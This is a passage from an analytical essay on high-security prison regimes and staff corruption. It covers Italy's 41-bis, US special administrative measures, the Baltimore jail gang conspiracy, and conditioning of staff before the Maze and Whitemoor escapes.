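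A prisoner under 41-bis normally gets one visit a month from relatives, which is recorded and takes place behind glass. If he has no visit, he may get a ten-minute call. Staff read his mail, he can spend time with only a few other prisoners, and his guards come from a specialised unit. An American official has to find a risk of death or serious injury, whereas 41-bis depends on the prisoner's links to an organisation. The prisoner can challenge a 41-bis order in a specialised court in Rome.

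Mafia bosses wanted the regime abolished. Witnesses said that Salvatore Riina, the head of Cosa Nostra, included its abolition in a list of demands to the state, and Italian courts found that Cosa Nostra's bombings in 1993 were partly an attempt to force the state to relax it. The rules must have made the bosses' lives harder, but their anger is only weak evidence that the regime cut off their orders, because a boss who still controlled his clan could also hate losing his family visits.

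Mafia murders fell steeply after the early 1990s. In the same years, police arrested many of Cosa Nostra's leaders, large numbers of members became state witnesses, and the bosses still free chose to attract less attention. No study appears to have separated the effect of 41-bis from the effects of these changes. Prisoners can usually leave the regime by cooperating with prosecutors, so it may have worked partly by pressuring them to talk, which is one of the critics' objections to it.

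The minister let more than 300 orders lapse in November 1993. A researcher with access to police files could compare the later activity of those prisoners' clans with that of clans whose bosses stayed under the regime. The prisoners were not chosen at random, but the comparison would still be better evidence than the bosses' complaints. The evidence for SAMs is no stronger, consisting of individual cases and the inspectors' opinions.

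Prisoners have also got around the regime. The Graviano brothers, two Sicilian Mafia bosses, both fathered children while under 41-bis in the 1990s. The usual explanations are that someone smuggled their wives in or their sperm out. Either would probably have needed help from prison staff.

### The objections and the courts

The most serious objection is the harm of isolation. Many SAMs prisoners spend nearly the whole day alone. The United Nations' prison standards, the Mandela Rules, prohibit solitary confinement for more than 15 days in a row, and SAMs can last for years. The government answers that these prisoners keep some contact with relatives, lawyers and staff, that they can earn more privileges, and that other people's lives are at stake. In *Babar Ahmad and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2012), the European Court of Human Rights allowed Britain to extradite terrorism suspects who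 might be held at ADX Florence and placed under SAMs. The court considered the isolation there partial and relative.

American courts have mostly deferred to the government. In *United States v. El-Hage* (2000), a federal appeals court upheld restrictions on an al-Qaeda suspect who had spent more than a year in isolation before his trial. The court accepted that the restrictions were meant to prevent further attacks and were reasonably related to that purpose.

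Lawyers complain that SAMs damage the defence. To find a witness, a lawyer may need to repeat something her client said, and after the Stewart case she has to wonder whether prosecutors will treat this as passing on a message. The government replies that it monitors legal conversations only under the separate order, with the safeguards described above. Judges have been somewhat more sceptical on this point. In 2002 a federal judge ruled that the government could not require lawyers for Richard Reid, who tried to blow up an airliner with a bomb in his shoe, to sign a promise to obey SAMs before seeing him.

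In 2013 Italy's Constitutional Court struck down limits on how often and how long prisoners held under the 41-bis regime could talk to their lawyers. The limits were certain to harm the defence but did little for security, since a dishonest lawyer could carry an order out of one short meeting. It is sensible to judge any restriction on communication the same way, by weighing the harm it does against the security it adds. Cutting a prisoner from ten calls to two helps if someone listens carefully to both, but if nobody listens, two calls are enough to pass on an order.

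Secrecy makes special administrative measures (SAMs) hard to challenge. Officials must give the prisoner written notice, but they can leave out some of the reasons to protect security. He must first complain through the Bureau of Prisons, even though the Attorney General made the finding against him. Officials reasonably argue that a full explanation might expose an informant, but an independent judge could read the evidence in private with little risk of that.

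Deciding whether to renew an order is the hardest of these problems. After five years without a forbidden message, a prisoner may have lost interest in his old associates, or he may simply have had no chance to reach them. His record looks the same either way, so good behaviour can't prove that he is safe, and officials can keep renewing the order because of what he did before his arrest. Under an explicit provision of Italian law, the passage of time alone is not enough to show that a prisoner's links are broken.

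In one extreme case, Italy renewed the order on Bernardo Provenzano, a former head of Cosa Nostra, in March 2016, when he was in severe cognitive decline. He died that July. In 2018 the European Court of Human Rights held that the renewal had breached the ban on inhuman or degrading treatment, because the authorities had not properly reassessed his condition.

Officials could instead look for current evidence, such as whether the organisation still exists and whether its members still try to contact the prisoner. They could also allow one more approved relative and monitor the calls closely. Officials would learn more from this than from another year of silence, though it carries some risk.

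### The staff who still see the prisoner

Nearly all of these restrictions concern people outside the prison or other prisoners. Officers still bring the prisoner his meals, search his cell and take him to the shower, and nurses still treat him. SAMs do little to protect these employees.

These limits may even increase the danger to prison staff, though this is an inference rather than a measured effect. A prisoner who can talk to almost nobody else has a strong reason to cultivate the officer at his door. An officer's help is worth more when there are fewer alternatives, as with the smuggling routes that English prisons tried to close, and under SAMs even a note to a brother may need an officer to carry it. A single smuggled phone, like those that gang members used in the Baltimore jail, would get around every limit on calls.

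Limits on outside contact give staff some protection, because people outside often help a prisoner compromise an employee. They can pay her, find out where she lives or threaten her family. The 2020 audit found that the bureau had failed to flag a letter in which a high-risk prisoner's wife described her plan to compromise a member of staff (The Washington Times, 2020). An FBI reader would have had a good chance of catching that letter. But reading mail would not have exposed another case in the same audit, in which a contract worker let prisoners use an unmonitored phone (The Algemeiner, *Prison Audit Finds Security Lapses in Handling of Terrorists*, 2020).

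One provision of SAMs does bear directly on grooming, because it allows microphones outside the cell to record what the prisoner says to other prisoners or to staff. In 2005 and 2006, the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General visited four prisons that held SAMs prisoners and found that only ADX Florence, where the builders had installed the equipment along with the cells, was recording these conversations. Investigators at the other prisons wanted to listen but lacked the equipment, staff and translators. The director of the Bureau of Prisons saw no value in putting microphones in every such cellblock, and neither the FBI nor the local prosecutors had ever asked for recordings.

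A prison that isolates someone this thoroughly should record what he says to staff and have someone from outside the unit listen to a sample. The listener should know what grooming sounds like, because someone listening only for talk of bombs will ignore the prisoner asking an officer how her daughter's exams went.

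## Finding collusion among staff: the Baltimore jail

An outside listener is most useful when the staff on a unit are covering for one another. Staff did this at the Baltimore City Detention Center, a jail run by Maryland, where the Black Guerrilla Family gang controlled much of daily life between 2009 and 2013. Federal prosecutors eventually won convictions against 24 officers for conspiring with the gang.

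### Tavon White's business

The jail held 2,400 to 3,000 people, most of them awaiting trial, and employed more than 700. *Special Joint Commission on Public Safety and Security* (Cherry, Eastwood and colleagues, 2013), the report of a commission of Maryland legislators, describes a complex dating from 1859, with poor lines of sight and doors that still opened with keys. The state meant it for short stays, but on one day in May 2013, 37% of its prisoners had been there for more than six months.

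Tavon White spent about four years in the jail awaiting trial for attempted murder. He became the gang's commander there in 2011, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Maryland (*BGF Leader Tavon White Sentenced To 12 Years In Prison*).

Gang leaders used smuggled phones to order drugs, tobacco and more phones, which suppliers delivered to officers. *19 New Defendants, Including 14 Correctional Officers, Indicted For Federal Racketeering*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Maryland, describes how officers carried the goods in under their clothes, inside their bodies, in their shoes or in sandwiches. The gang controlled the trade inside because its members held jobs as "working men", prisoners who were paid to help out and could move around the building. Customers paid with prepaid debit cards, and officers got money, gifts or a share of the profits.

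One gang leader had marijuana bought at $350 an ounce and sold in one-gram bags at $50 each, a profit of $1,050 an ounce, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Maryland's *Two Correctional Officers, Two Inmates And A Jail Contract Employee Convicted*. Cooke and colleagues put the gang's income from contraband at $16,000 a month. Even if all of that had been profit from marijuana, the gang would have needed to sell only about half an ounce a day, an amount small enough to fit easily in a sandwich.

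White also had sexual relationships with four officers and made all of them pregnant. He allegedly gave one a diamond ring and three of them luxury cars, and two got tattoos of his name. At a later trial he testified that he never forced an officer to take part, because he had his children's mothers and "plenty of other guards willing to do it for money". This testimony was self-serving, but some of the evidence fits it. A contract worker in the kitchen smuggled drugs partly to repay White, yet she stopped helping another gang leader when he failed to pay her, so blackmail alone doesn't seem to explain what she did.

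### Why supervisors didn't stop it

Supervisors can't be everywhere, so they rely on officers to notice what other officers are doing. But an officer might act as a lookout for a colleague instead. The Baltimore indictment alleged that one officer stood guard outside a closet while another had sex with a prisoner inside, according to the DEA's *13 Correctional Officers Among 25 Alleged BGF Gang Members And Associates Indicted* (2013). Both officers later pleaded guilty to the conspiracy. A two-person rule would not have helped, because they were already working together.

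Searches failed for a similar reason, since a warning from one disloyal officer was enough to spoil a search of the whole jail. Investigators intercepted calls on 21 December 2012 and 6 January 2013 in which two of the officers White had made pregnant warned him of searches. After the second warning, he said he would call everyone in his phone and let them know.

Suppose 4% of a jail's staff would warn the gang, roughly the share that 27 officers make up among 700 employees. If managers brief 30 randomly chosen staff before a search, the chance that at least one will warn the gang is 71% (1 − 0.96³⁰). If they brief only five, the chance is 18%. The risk may be higher on the wings where the gang's leaders live, because officers who work for them have reason to seek posts there.

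An honest officer who suspected a colleague of smuggling had to decide whom to tell. If she told someone who was also involved, that person would not act on her report, and the gang might learn her name. She might also doubt that telling anyone would help. According to court documents in the case, officers thought the jail was unlikely to fire or seriously discipline them even if it caught them smuggling.

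They had some reason to think so. Maryland law let a prison suspend an officer without pay only if she faced a felony charge, and smuggling drugs or phones to a prisoner was generally a misdemeanour.

### The bargain with a gang leader

Managers may also have liked White's effect on violence. At his sentencing in February 2015, the prosecutor Robert Harding said that White "became a favorite of prison officials because he quelled violence", partly through a rule against stabbings by gang members (Associated Press, *Inmate at center of Baltimore jail scandal gets 12 years*). Harding also called him a positive influence in a way.

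Harding was asking the judge to reward his main witness, and he gave no figures. Other evidence suggests that White controlled violence more than he opposed it. In a recorded call, he boasted that nobody could stab anyone without his permission. One officer opened cell doors for gang members, who beat a prisoner at least once. White also testified that officers helped him smuggle in knives, according to CBS News' *5 Convicted In Baltimore Jail Racketeering Conspiracy*.

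Still, it is plausible that officials valued him, because officers depend on prisoners to keep order and managers are held responsible for stabbings and riots. A manager whose jail is quieter because of a gang leader has little reason to ask how he keeps it that way. Its violence figures may look better than those of a jail without collusion, even while the gang exploits other prisoners. In Baltimore, the gang extorted protection money from prisoners who weren't members, and relatives outside often paid it.

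A manager could learn about such a bargain by asking those relatives, who can complain without going through the jail's officers. She could also look at who gets the trusted jobs. In February 2013, White told an officer that he had ordered working prisoners to give up their jobs or get hit. If prisoners keep resigning from good jobs without a convincing reason, someone other than the managers may be choosing who gets them.

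### How outsiders built the case

In 2011 the state prison department, police forces and prosecutors set up the Maryland Prison Task Force, which met regularly and produced leads for investigators. *This Is My Jail* (2014), a New Yorker article, recounts that the FBI tapped phones and recorded the call in which White said "This is my jail".

On 14 February 2013, federal agents and 30 trusted officers from outside Baltimore searched gang members and their cells without warning and found important evidence. The head of the prison department and a few of his senior staff had secretly arranged for the officers. The outside investigation still needed some help from within the department, but very few people had to know about it.

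Prosecutors announced charges against 25 people in April, including 13 officers. In November they charged 19 more people, including 14 officers, citing new evidence. Some of that evidence probably came from defendants. White had begun cooperating within days of being charged, and by November, 16 of the first 25 defendants had pleaded guilty.

The final tally comes from *Two Former Correctional Officers Sentenced To Prison For A Racketeering Conspiracy* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Maryland, 2015), and the roles come from the lists of defendants.

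| | Charged | Convicted | Acquitted | Died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officers | 27 | 24 | 3 | 0 |
| Prisoners | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Outside suppliers | 7 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Kitchen worker | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 44 | 40 | 3 | 1 |

White got 12 years, to run at the same time as a 20-year state sentence for attempted murder. Steven Loney, who commanded the gang in one of the jail's buildings, got nine years. The officers' sentences were much shorter. Two got 42 months, and a third, who had smuggled drugs and warned prisoners of searches, got 32 months, according to *Correctional Officer Sentenced In Baltimore Jail Racketeering Conspiracy*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Maryland. Others got 24 and 20 months.

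Cooperating witnesses helped prosecutors reach people whom the phone calls alone might not have exposed, but relying on them had drawbacks. White, who had led the gang, got a slightly shorter sentence than Kenneth Parham, a lesser member, who got 12 years and seven months. Jurors also did not always believe the witnesses. White testified for five days at the only trial, which had eight defendants, five of them officers, and the jury acquitted three. The lawyer for one of the three called the government's case a "house of cards" that fell with White's testimony. All three had already lost their jobs. A manipulative prisoner who helps investigators identify corrupt staff can manipulate the investigators too.

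Phone calls are better evidence, because the speakers don't know that anyone is listening. If a manager tells only the evening shift about a planned search, and the calls show that a prisoner heard of it within the hour, investigators have a short list of suspects even if the search finds nothing or never takes place. This method is only an inference from the Baltimore calls, and it requires someone outside the jail to be listening already.

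The investigation was slow and required many investigators. White took command of the gang the year the task force started work and kept it for about two years. Nearly eight weeks passed between the first of the two intercepted warnings and the surprise search. Investigators might have lost the rest of the evidence if they had acted at once, but waiting left prisoners under the gang's control. About 170 agents and officers took part in the April arrests and searches, and an FBI official complained that jail corruption diverted investigators from violence on the streets.

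The case for outside investigation is therefore based on a clear success at one jail, without a comparison of prisons that use it and prisons that don't. The success is impressive because the jail's own checks had failed for years. But outside investigators don't publicize investigations that find nothing, so nobody can tell from such cases how often they miss a ring like White's.

### Whether Maryland's reforms worked

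The legislators' commission made 18 recommendations in December 2013. It wanted the state to give every new officer applicant a polygraph test, apply the same screening to everyone entering a prison, and bring in outsiders to audit security every three years. It also wanted more annual training, more staff, longer sentences for smuggling phones, and unpaid suspension for any employee charged with bringing in contraband.

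The polygraph tests, like other vetting at hiring, would probably have come too early to catch some of the officers in this case. The two who were sentenced to 32 and 24 months had joined in 2007 and 2006, before White arrived.

Uniform screening was a sensible recommendation, but the department said it already required everyone entering a prison, including officers, to pass through a metal detector and have a thorough pat search. The commission's members went through a metal detector when they toured the jail, but they used the entrance for visitors and civilian staff. Officers had meanwhile been bringing drugs through the main entrances for years. An outside audit would be more useful than another policy, if the auditors arrive unannounced and watch officers search colleagues who are their friends.

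The proposal on unpaid suspension addressed the officers' belief that nothing would happen to them. It might deter some, but it would also have left the three acquitted officers without pay while they awaited trial. The draft law would restore lost pay to suspended officers who weren't convicted of a felony, but it didn't clearly cover misdemeanour cases.

The most encouraging evidence came from a neighbouring prison, where in April 2013 the department installed a system that let only approved mobile numbers connect. Prisoners were soon lining up at the payphones, which Cherry and colleagues took as a sign that the system worked very well. This is an informal before-and-after comparison, but the inference is reasonable because a prisoner with a working mobile has little need to queue. The department was about to switch on the same system at the jail, for $3.9 million a year. Blocking calls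 would hamper a business like White's, but it would also stop investigators from overhearing further warnings.

The old jail closed before anyone could see how the reforms would work there in the long term. In July 2015 Governor Larry Hogan announced that he was closing it, and the state moved the prisoners to other buildings. The commission had backed a plan to replace the jail in stages over more than a decade. Closing it got people out of a decrepit building that was hard to supervise, but officers and gang members could still form the same relationships elsewhere.

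In October 2016, federal prosecutors charged 80 people, including 18 officers, over a smuggling conspiracy at another state prison, the Eastern Correctional Institution on Maryland's Eastern Shore. The reforms evidently hadn't ended collusion in the state's prisons. They may have made it rarer, but no one has a reliable count from before or after.

The staffing shortage doesn't seem to have been fixed either. In 2010 the department calculated that it needed 377 more officer positions to staff its prisons safely. A union report in 2023 put the shortage at more than 3,400, according to Maryland Matters' *AFSCME report*, though the union has an interest in a high number and may have counted differently than the department did.

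The phone system probably helped, and outside audits were a good idea, but there is no measured evidence that the package as a whole reduced collusion.

### A complaint in the Brooklyn jail

Even one relationship can be hard to report if the couple have friends among the staff. Ronell Wilson, who had murdered two undercover detectives, was in the federal jail in Brooklyn from 2011 while a court reconsidered his death sentence. He had a sexual relationship with an officer, Nancy Gonzalez, for months, and they had a child. A judge sentenced her to a year and a day in prison.

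The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Management of the Special Programs Unit at the Federal Bureau of Prisons* (2015) explains how he came to be on her unit. Managers didn't think they could defend keeping him in segregation. They chose a unit of about 30 people, most with mental health conditions, because they thought staff could watch him more easily there. The chief psychologist disagreed and thought he might victimise the others. Managers gave the officers no special instructions about him, and staff mostly treated him like anyone else. Lieutenants, who supervised the officers, typically spent about five minutes on the unit in each eight-hour shift.

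Prisoners saw much more. They testified that Gonzalez kissed Wilson in the activity room when she was supposed to be doing her rounds. One said he and another prisoner had sent a handwritten complaint to the jail's head of security. Wilson allegedly got hold of the complaint and questioned the unit's prisoners one by one to find out who had written it.

It is uncertain how much staff helped Wilson. Cooke and colleagues say that other officers shielded Gonzalez. But the inspector general's investigators could not substantiate that an officer had passed the complaint to Gonzalez, who then gave it to Wilson. They also couldn't confirm the accounts of bullying, partly because staff had written no reports of it. Some staff admitted that prisoners might have been too frightened to speak up at the time. Staff who were shielding Gonzalez would probably not have written reports, so the lack of reports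 is weak evidence either way.

The jail's procedures made a leak possible. An officer on each unit collected and screened the outgoing mail at 1 a.m., and the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General found that the rules on sealed complaints in the unit's mailboxes needed clarifying. An officer or her friends could therefore end up handling a complaint about her. A locked box that only someone from outside the jail can open would be a cheap improvement.

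Sending copies of a complaint to two people makes it less likely to be buried but more likely to expose the prisoner who wrote it. If each recipient has an independent 4% chance of being compromised, the chance that both will bury the complaint is 0.16%, but the chance that at least one will reveal who wrote it rises from 4% to almost 8%. A prisoner who fears retaliation may reasonably prefer one recipient with no ties to the jail.

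### What stops staff from reporting

Officers have some of the same fears. In *Prison staff* (June 2026), Frow-Jones described what discouraged staff at two men's prisons in England and Wales from reporting wrongdoing. They feared discipline from managers and retaliation from colleagues, and they believed that nothing would be done anyway, so ignoring wrongdoing could be easier than reporting it. The findings appear to come from the same research as her 2024 thesis, so they are not independent confirmation.

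In her thesis survey, 88.6% of staff said they would report wrongdoing to their manager, but they were less willing to report the specific examples she gave them, except for the four most serious. The minor breaches that are most worth catching early may therefore go unreported.

Anonymity may protect a reporter less than managers think. An officer whom Frow-Jones called Maurice explained how he could work out who wrote an anonymous report. In the evening, about 15 officers might be on duty, with two or three on each unit. He would check the time on the report, see who was working and read what the reporter had noticed, which would leave three candidates at most. The prison could make the reporter harder to identify by removing the time before anyone local reads the report, and by waiting a few days to act when nobody is in danger.

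Staff in England and Wales filed 98,062 corruption-prevention intelligence reports in 2023, far more than the few hundred that went to the integrity hotline. But the intelligence reports also cover attempts at conditioning, conflicts of interest and breaches of professional standards. An officer may readily report a prisoner for pestering a new colleague but say nothing about a corrupt friend she works with every night.

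Prisons can also punish staff who don't report corruption. The prison service warns staff that failing to report it can be a disciplinary offence. Over four years, it investigated between 43 and 93 people a year for failing to report misconduct by others, and dismissed none of them. Harsher penalties might make some people speak sooner, but they would also give anyone who had already kept quiet for a month a reason never to report. An officer who reports late should therefore be in less trouble than one who never reports.

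### Prisoners as informants

Prisoners often know about a relationship before managers do, as they did in Brooklyn, so a prison that ignores them loses some of its best information. But an informant may lie to get a transfer, a lighter sentence or revenge on a strict officer, and a gang could use false reports to get rid of honest staff.

Researchers have found problems with relying on informants. Marquart and Roebuck (1985) studied a Texas prison where officers got much of their information through a privileged group of prisoners, who collected it from the rest. This gave staff a lot of information but let those prisoners decide what to pass on. In 2004, Northwestern University's Center on Wrongful Convictions found that false testimony from informants with incentives to lie had played a part in 51 of 111 American death row cases that ended in exoneration. The figure shows how much damage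 a believable false informant can do, but not how often informants lie, because it covers only cases that had gone wrong.

Official records don't show how often prisoners' complaints about staff are true. Between fiscal years 2010 and 2014, there were 27 allegations, from any source, of sexual abuse by staff at the Brooklyn jail, and investigators had substantiated two by March 2015. The other 25 probably include both false allegations and true ones that investigators couldn't prove.

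An investigator should therefore use a prisoner's report mainly to decide where to look. If a prisoner says that an officer visits one cell every night at two, the investigator can check the camera footage without trusting him. A report that gives a time and place is more useful than a bare accusation, and easier to disprove if it is false.

She also has to protect him. Under a procedure at the Brooklyn jail, prisoners whom gang members had threatened to kill checked in with an officer every two hours while they were out of their cells. That may help against other prisoners, but it protects someone who has reported an officer poorly, because his safety then depends on that officer's colleagues. Moving him to another cell the next morning can identify him as the person who made the report. If he has to move, it would be safer to transfer several prisoners at once, for reasons the unit's staff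 have heard before.

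## How a whole unit comes under its captives' control

In Baltimore, prosecutors could name the officers who had conspired with the gang. Prisoners can also gain control of a unit without corrupting any particular employee, through conditioning, which means gradually getting the whole staff used to doing less than the rules require. A prisoner who has groomed one officer can threaten to reveal what she has done, but conditioning doesn't depend on a secret. When officers stop going into the television room, for example, everyone on the shift knows about it.

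*The Billy Wright Inquiry* (MacLean, Coyle and Oliver, 2010) describes television rooms as a typical example in English prisons. Prisoners hang something over the windows and shut the door. A determined officer takes it down while they shout abuse at him, but a less determined one tells them to take it down and does nothing when they don't. Before long the determined officer feels that his colleagues aren't backing him, and he gives up too. The prisoners now have a room where they can do business unobserved. They may have planned this from the start, or it may have come about through a series of unconnected incidents.

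The officer who enforces the rule about curtains takes all the abuse, while everyone on the unit shares the benefit. As more of his colleagues give up, he also starts to look unreasonable, because he is the only one still enforcing it.

Managers can miss the decline if it is slow enough. Suppose a unit must search 100 cells a month, but the number its officers search falls by 5% each month. After two years they are searching 29 (100 × 0.95²⁴). A manager who compares each month with the last never sees a drop of more than five searches, and an officer who joined after 18 months thinks 40 is normal. To see the full decline, someone has to compare the current figure with the original 100.

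### The orderlies at the Maze

The Maze, near Belfast, held mostly members of Northern Ireland's republican and loyalist paramilitary groups. On 25 September 1983, 38 Provisional IRA prisoners took over one of its H-shaped blocks, H7, and left the block in the lorry that had delivered their meal. Hennessy (1984), in *Report of Inquiry into the Security Arrangements at HM Prison, Maze*, reconstructed the escape from interviews with 115 past and present staff, prisoners' accounts and documents the escapers left behind.

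Hennessy, then the chief inspector of prisons for England and Wales, thought the prison's physical defences were good, with two exceptions. The prisoners therefore had to wear down the staff, and he concluded that this conditioning was deliberate. Officers in H7 grew complacent, and the block got a reputation for being "liberal". Across the prison, staff left security grilles unlocked and posts unattended, and let orderlies (prisoners who cleaned and did other jobs) move about too freely.

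The prisoners managed this quickly. Many republicans had been on protest until November 1982, and when they stopped, the prison had to find them work. According to Hansard, the official record of debates, Northern Ireland Secretary James Prior told Parliament that one of them, Brendan McFarlane, became an orderly because the governor thought him too dangerous to move around the prison for workshops and training. This was a sensible reason to keep him in the block, but the cleaning work gave an IRA leader an excuse to stand beside any gate there.

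Hennessy called the choice of McFarlane and two other orderlies, Storey and Mead, "serious errors of judgement". By the day of the escape, 24 of H7's 125 prisoners were orderlies, or nearly one in five. Through their work, they learned where officers stood and who could reach an alarm. Hennessy also recommended that the prison never bring back the job of gate lodge orderly, to stop orderlies from learning about the main gate.

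At about 2.30 p.m., five orderlies with smuggled handguns took up positions near the officers who might raise the alarm. Mead asked a senior officer if they could discuss a personal problem in private, which got him into the office with both men in charge. McFarlane asked to sweep the entrance lobby, and the officer there unlocked the gate for him. Two others walked into the tea room, where four officers were on a break. By 2.50 the prisoners held the whole block without anyone outside it knowing.

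H7 was fully staffed that afternoon, with 24 officers, or about one for every five prisoners. This didn't help much because the orderlies knew where to find the officers, and none of the officers thought it odd to have an orderly nearby. Six more officers in the tea room would probably have been taken hostage too. An officer outside the prisoners' reach would have been more useful, if he was expecting to hear from the block. Hennessy recommended routine calls or codewords between each block and the emergency control room. The prisoners held H7 for more than an hour before they drove away, so a call every 15 minutes would have given a captured officer about four chances to raise the alarm by leaving out the codeword.

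Staff elsewhere also missed chances to stop the escape. The officer at the first internal gate recognised the lorry's driver and his orderly and let them through, with 37 prisoners in the back. Another officer let them through the next gate. At the main gate an officer pressed an alarm, but when the control room called to check, a colleague held at gunpoint said it was an accident, and the control room believed him. A further call raised the alarm properly at 4.12, when prisoners were about to get out through the gate. Thirty-five got beyond the perimeter, and 19 were still free when Hennessy reported. An officer, James Ferris, died after a prisoner stabbed him.

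The H7 orderlies can hardly have conditioned all of these people. Some of the failures look like ordinary slackness, which Hennessy blamed partly on managers who had tolerated it for years. Many officers also resented government decisions to let prisoners wear their own clothes and have more visits, and some seemed to think these decisions justified a laissez-faire attitude. Hennessy found that the clothes themselves contributed little or nothing to the escape. Lack of courage doesn't explain the failures either, since staff at the gate resisted bravely once they saw what was happening and ruined the plan to drive out in the lorry.

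### The same prison fourteen years later

Hennessy made 73 recommendations. Prior told Parliament in February 1984 that the government had carried out 27, and by July the number had reached 43, according to Hansard (1984). He expected to complete most of the rest by the end of the year. The prison had also issued new orders on manipulation and on choosing orderlies. But in 1989 a junior governor told the governor that staff had received no training in the five years since Hennessy's report.

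On 27 December 1997, three prisoners at the Maze from the Irish National Liberation Army, a republican group, shot dead the loyalist leader Billy Wright in a prison van outside the block where his faction and theirs both lived. They reached him by going through a hole in a fence and over the roof. MacLean and colleagues investigated and found that prisoners had taken control of far more of the Maze than in 1983.

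When the blocks opened, officers supervised each wing from an office on it. As they lost control, they retreated to a spot just inside the entrance, and prisoners took over the office for recreation. Prisoners already mixed with the neighbouring wing in the evenings, and they pressed staff to let them mix during the day too. Managers eventually agreed, and staff locked the grilles open, which turned two wings of up to 25 men each into one group of up to 50. In July 1994 managers also formally accepted that prisoners were crossing the middle of the block to visit the other side, hoping at least to limit how many did.

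In the same year the prison withdrew its officers from the wings. Martin Mogg, a senior official who later became the Maze's governor, argued that they were already confined to the top of the wing and went further only when prisoners invited them or they had a specific task. Prisoners threatened the officers every day, and the IRA liked having them there because it could manipulate them. The officers' union agreed that posting them there was a waste. Opponents feared that the prison would lose its means of observing the prisoners. A security governor noted that officers did work on the wings at Maghaberry, another Northern Irish prison, and that it got much more information from prisoners.

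Mogg may well have been right by 1994, because it is hard to see what good the officers were doing. But only the earlier concessions had made them useless there. Managers at the Maze repeatedly approved what was already happening, and each time they had a reasonable case.

Once officers stopped walking the wings, they could no longer count the prisoners properly. They ticked off the men they happened to see and assumed the rest were there. Kenneth McCamley, a principal officer, told the inquiry that if he knew his block held 90 men, he could see no logic in reporting 89. Officers were also supposed to check cell walls and bars for damage, which McCamley described as glancing in to see whether there was a pile of rubble.

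The prisoners negotiated how many cells staff could check. In June 1997 loyalist prisoners encouraged officers to check every cell one day, then told them the next day that they had done enough for the week. Managers cancelled the prisoners' visits as a punishment. That evening somebody petrol-bombed the homes of two officers, and a senior governor received a death threat. Several days later, managers restored the visits after negotiating with the prisoners. The prisoners had reportedly accepted six cell checks a day before the dispute. They first offered three, then agreed to five areas on each wing. The inquiry thought the dispute left the prisoners slightly better off.

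A reduction from six checks to five is small, but if each dispute removed a sixth of the remaining checks, about 48% ((5/6)⁴) would be left after four disputes.

Calling all of this conditioning is a little unfair, because the word suggests that prisoners had lulled the staff. Paramilitaries murdered 29 prison officers during the conflict, so an officer who gave way may have judged the danger accurately, and training would not have protected his home from attack. Narey (1998) led an inquiry after Wright's murder and an escape the same month. He intended many of his recommendations to make the prison safer for staff as well as prisoners, and officers probably needed to feel safer before they could enforce anything.

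Officers also needed managers who would back them. The prison service's chief psychologist, Jacqueline Bates-Gaston, reported that an officer had asked her why he should say no when a governor would say yes. She had offered to help train staff to resist conditioning, but managers never accepted. Mogg conceded that most of the difficulty lay with management, but he worried that such training would only encourage more "game-playing" until managers had decided what the Maze was for.

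### Whitemoor and the fillet steaks

Whitemoor, a high-security prison in Cambridgeshire, had a special secure unit, enclosed by its own wall, for prisoners who posed the greatest risk. On the evening of 9 September 1994 it held ten men, guarded by seven officers. Four of the officers were playing Scrabble, one was reading and two were in the unit's control room. At 8.10 staff in the main prison's control room phoned to tell them that prisoners were climbing over the wall.

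Five IRA members and an armed robber escaped from the unit. Mills's *Officers played Scrabble as prisoners fled* lists two guns, bolt cutters, a 30-foot rope ladder and nearly £500 in cash among their equipment. They shot and wounded an officer, but police and prison staff caught all six within about two hours. Searchers later found a pound of the explosive Semtex in the false bottom of a paintbox.

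Sir John Woodcock, a former chief inspector of constabulary, investigated the escape and concluded in *Report of the enquiry into the escape of six prisoners* (1994) that staff ignored so many procedures so regularly that the men could have escaped on any day of the week. *IRA escape a `disaster waiting to happen'* (Mills, 1994) quotes his account of how this began. In 1992 a woman visiting the unit complained about rub-down searches, in which an officer runs their hands over a person's clothes, and the Prison Service suspended them. Officials and a minister passed the question back and forth for 17 months. Woodcock called the suspension "a victory for inmates' power" and thought it taught staff that security didn't matter.

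The privileges then grew. A London Review of Books review of *The Escape from Whitemoor Prison on Friday, 9 September 1994* draws many examples from Woodcock. Officers travelled up to 25 miles to collect prisoners' shopping, which on one day included 16 fillet steaks and 24 lamb chops. One prisoner threw a bag of potatoes at an officer because the potatoes were too small. When a prisoner complained about the lack of privacy in the hobbies room, staff let the men cover its window with a sheet, and later with net curtains. Blinds shaded the television room, and a large refrigerator blocked the gym window.

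The food deliveries gave people a way to smuggle things in, and the curtains gave prisoners a place to make a ladder out of sight. They could hide the ladder among their belongings because they had so many. One man had more than 300 items in 23 boxes. At 30 seconds per item, an officer would have needed at least two and a half hours to search them, so it isn't surprising that staff didn't finish the searches.

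The managers had some reasons to be generous. The men lived in a very small space for years, and Michael Howard, the Home Secretary, defended their privileges in January 1994 as compensation for the claustrophobia. Managers also feared another riot like the one at Strangeways prison in Manchester in 1990, and believed that nobody could escape from the unit. But a prison can make confinement more bearable without making it harder to see or search prisoners. For example, the managers could have had the steaks cooked in the prison's own kitchen and kept the windows clear.

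*Staff at Semtex prison knew of security failings* (Mills, 1994) reports that someone smuggled three cameras and £500 into the unit about a month before the escape, and that a middle-ranking governor raised his concern. The chief inspector of prisons, Stephen Tumim, had also visited, but Woodcock found that he had been relatively uncritical.

Nobody has established how the guns got in. Woodcock suspected that they came in during visits. But when the escapers went on trial, officers testified that staff had put every visitor through metal detectors and X-ray equipment, and it emerged that only the officers themselves went unsearched. The Independent reported that one retired officer, who mended tennis rackets as a sideline, admitted that he used to carry covered rackets past the equipment. The officers had an obvious reason to say they had searched visitors properly. The judge stopped the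 trial because of a prejudicial newspaper article, so no jury decided whom to believe. Hennessy had also been unable to find out how the guns got into the Maze.

Woodcock made 64 recommendations. The unit reopened in June 1995 with stronger defences, mandatory operating standards and specially chosen staff, and the government introduced visits without physical contact for the riskiest prisoners (Hansard, 1995). General Sir John Learmont reviewed progress later that year and reported a "sea change for the better" at Whitemoor (Hansard, 1995). The review was not entirely independent, because Woodcock took part in assessing his own recommendations. It relied on experienced people's judgement of conditions before and after the changes, and did not count how much contraband was getting in.

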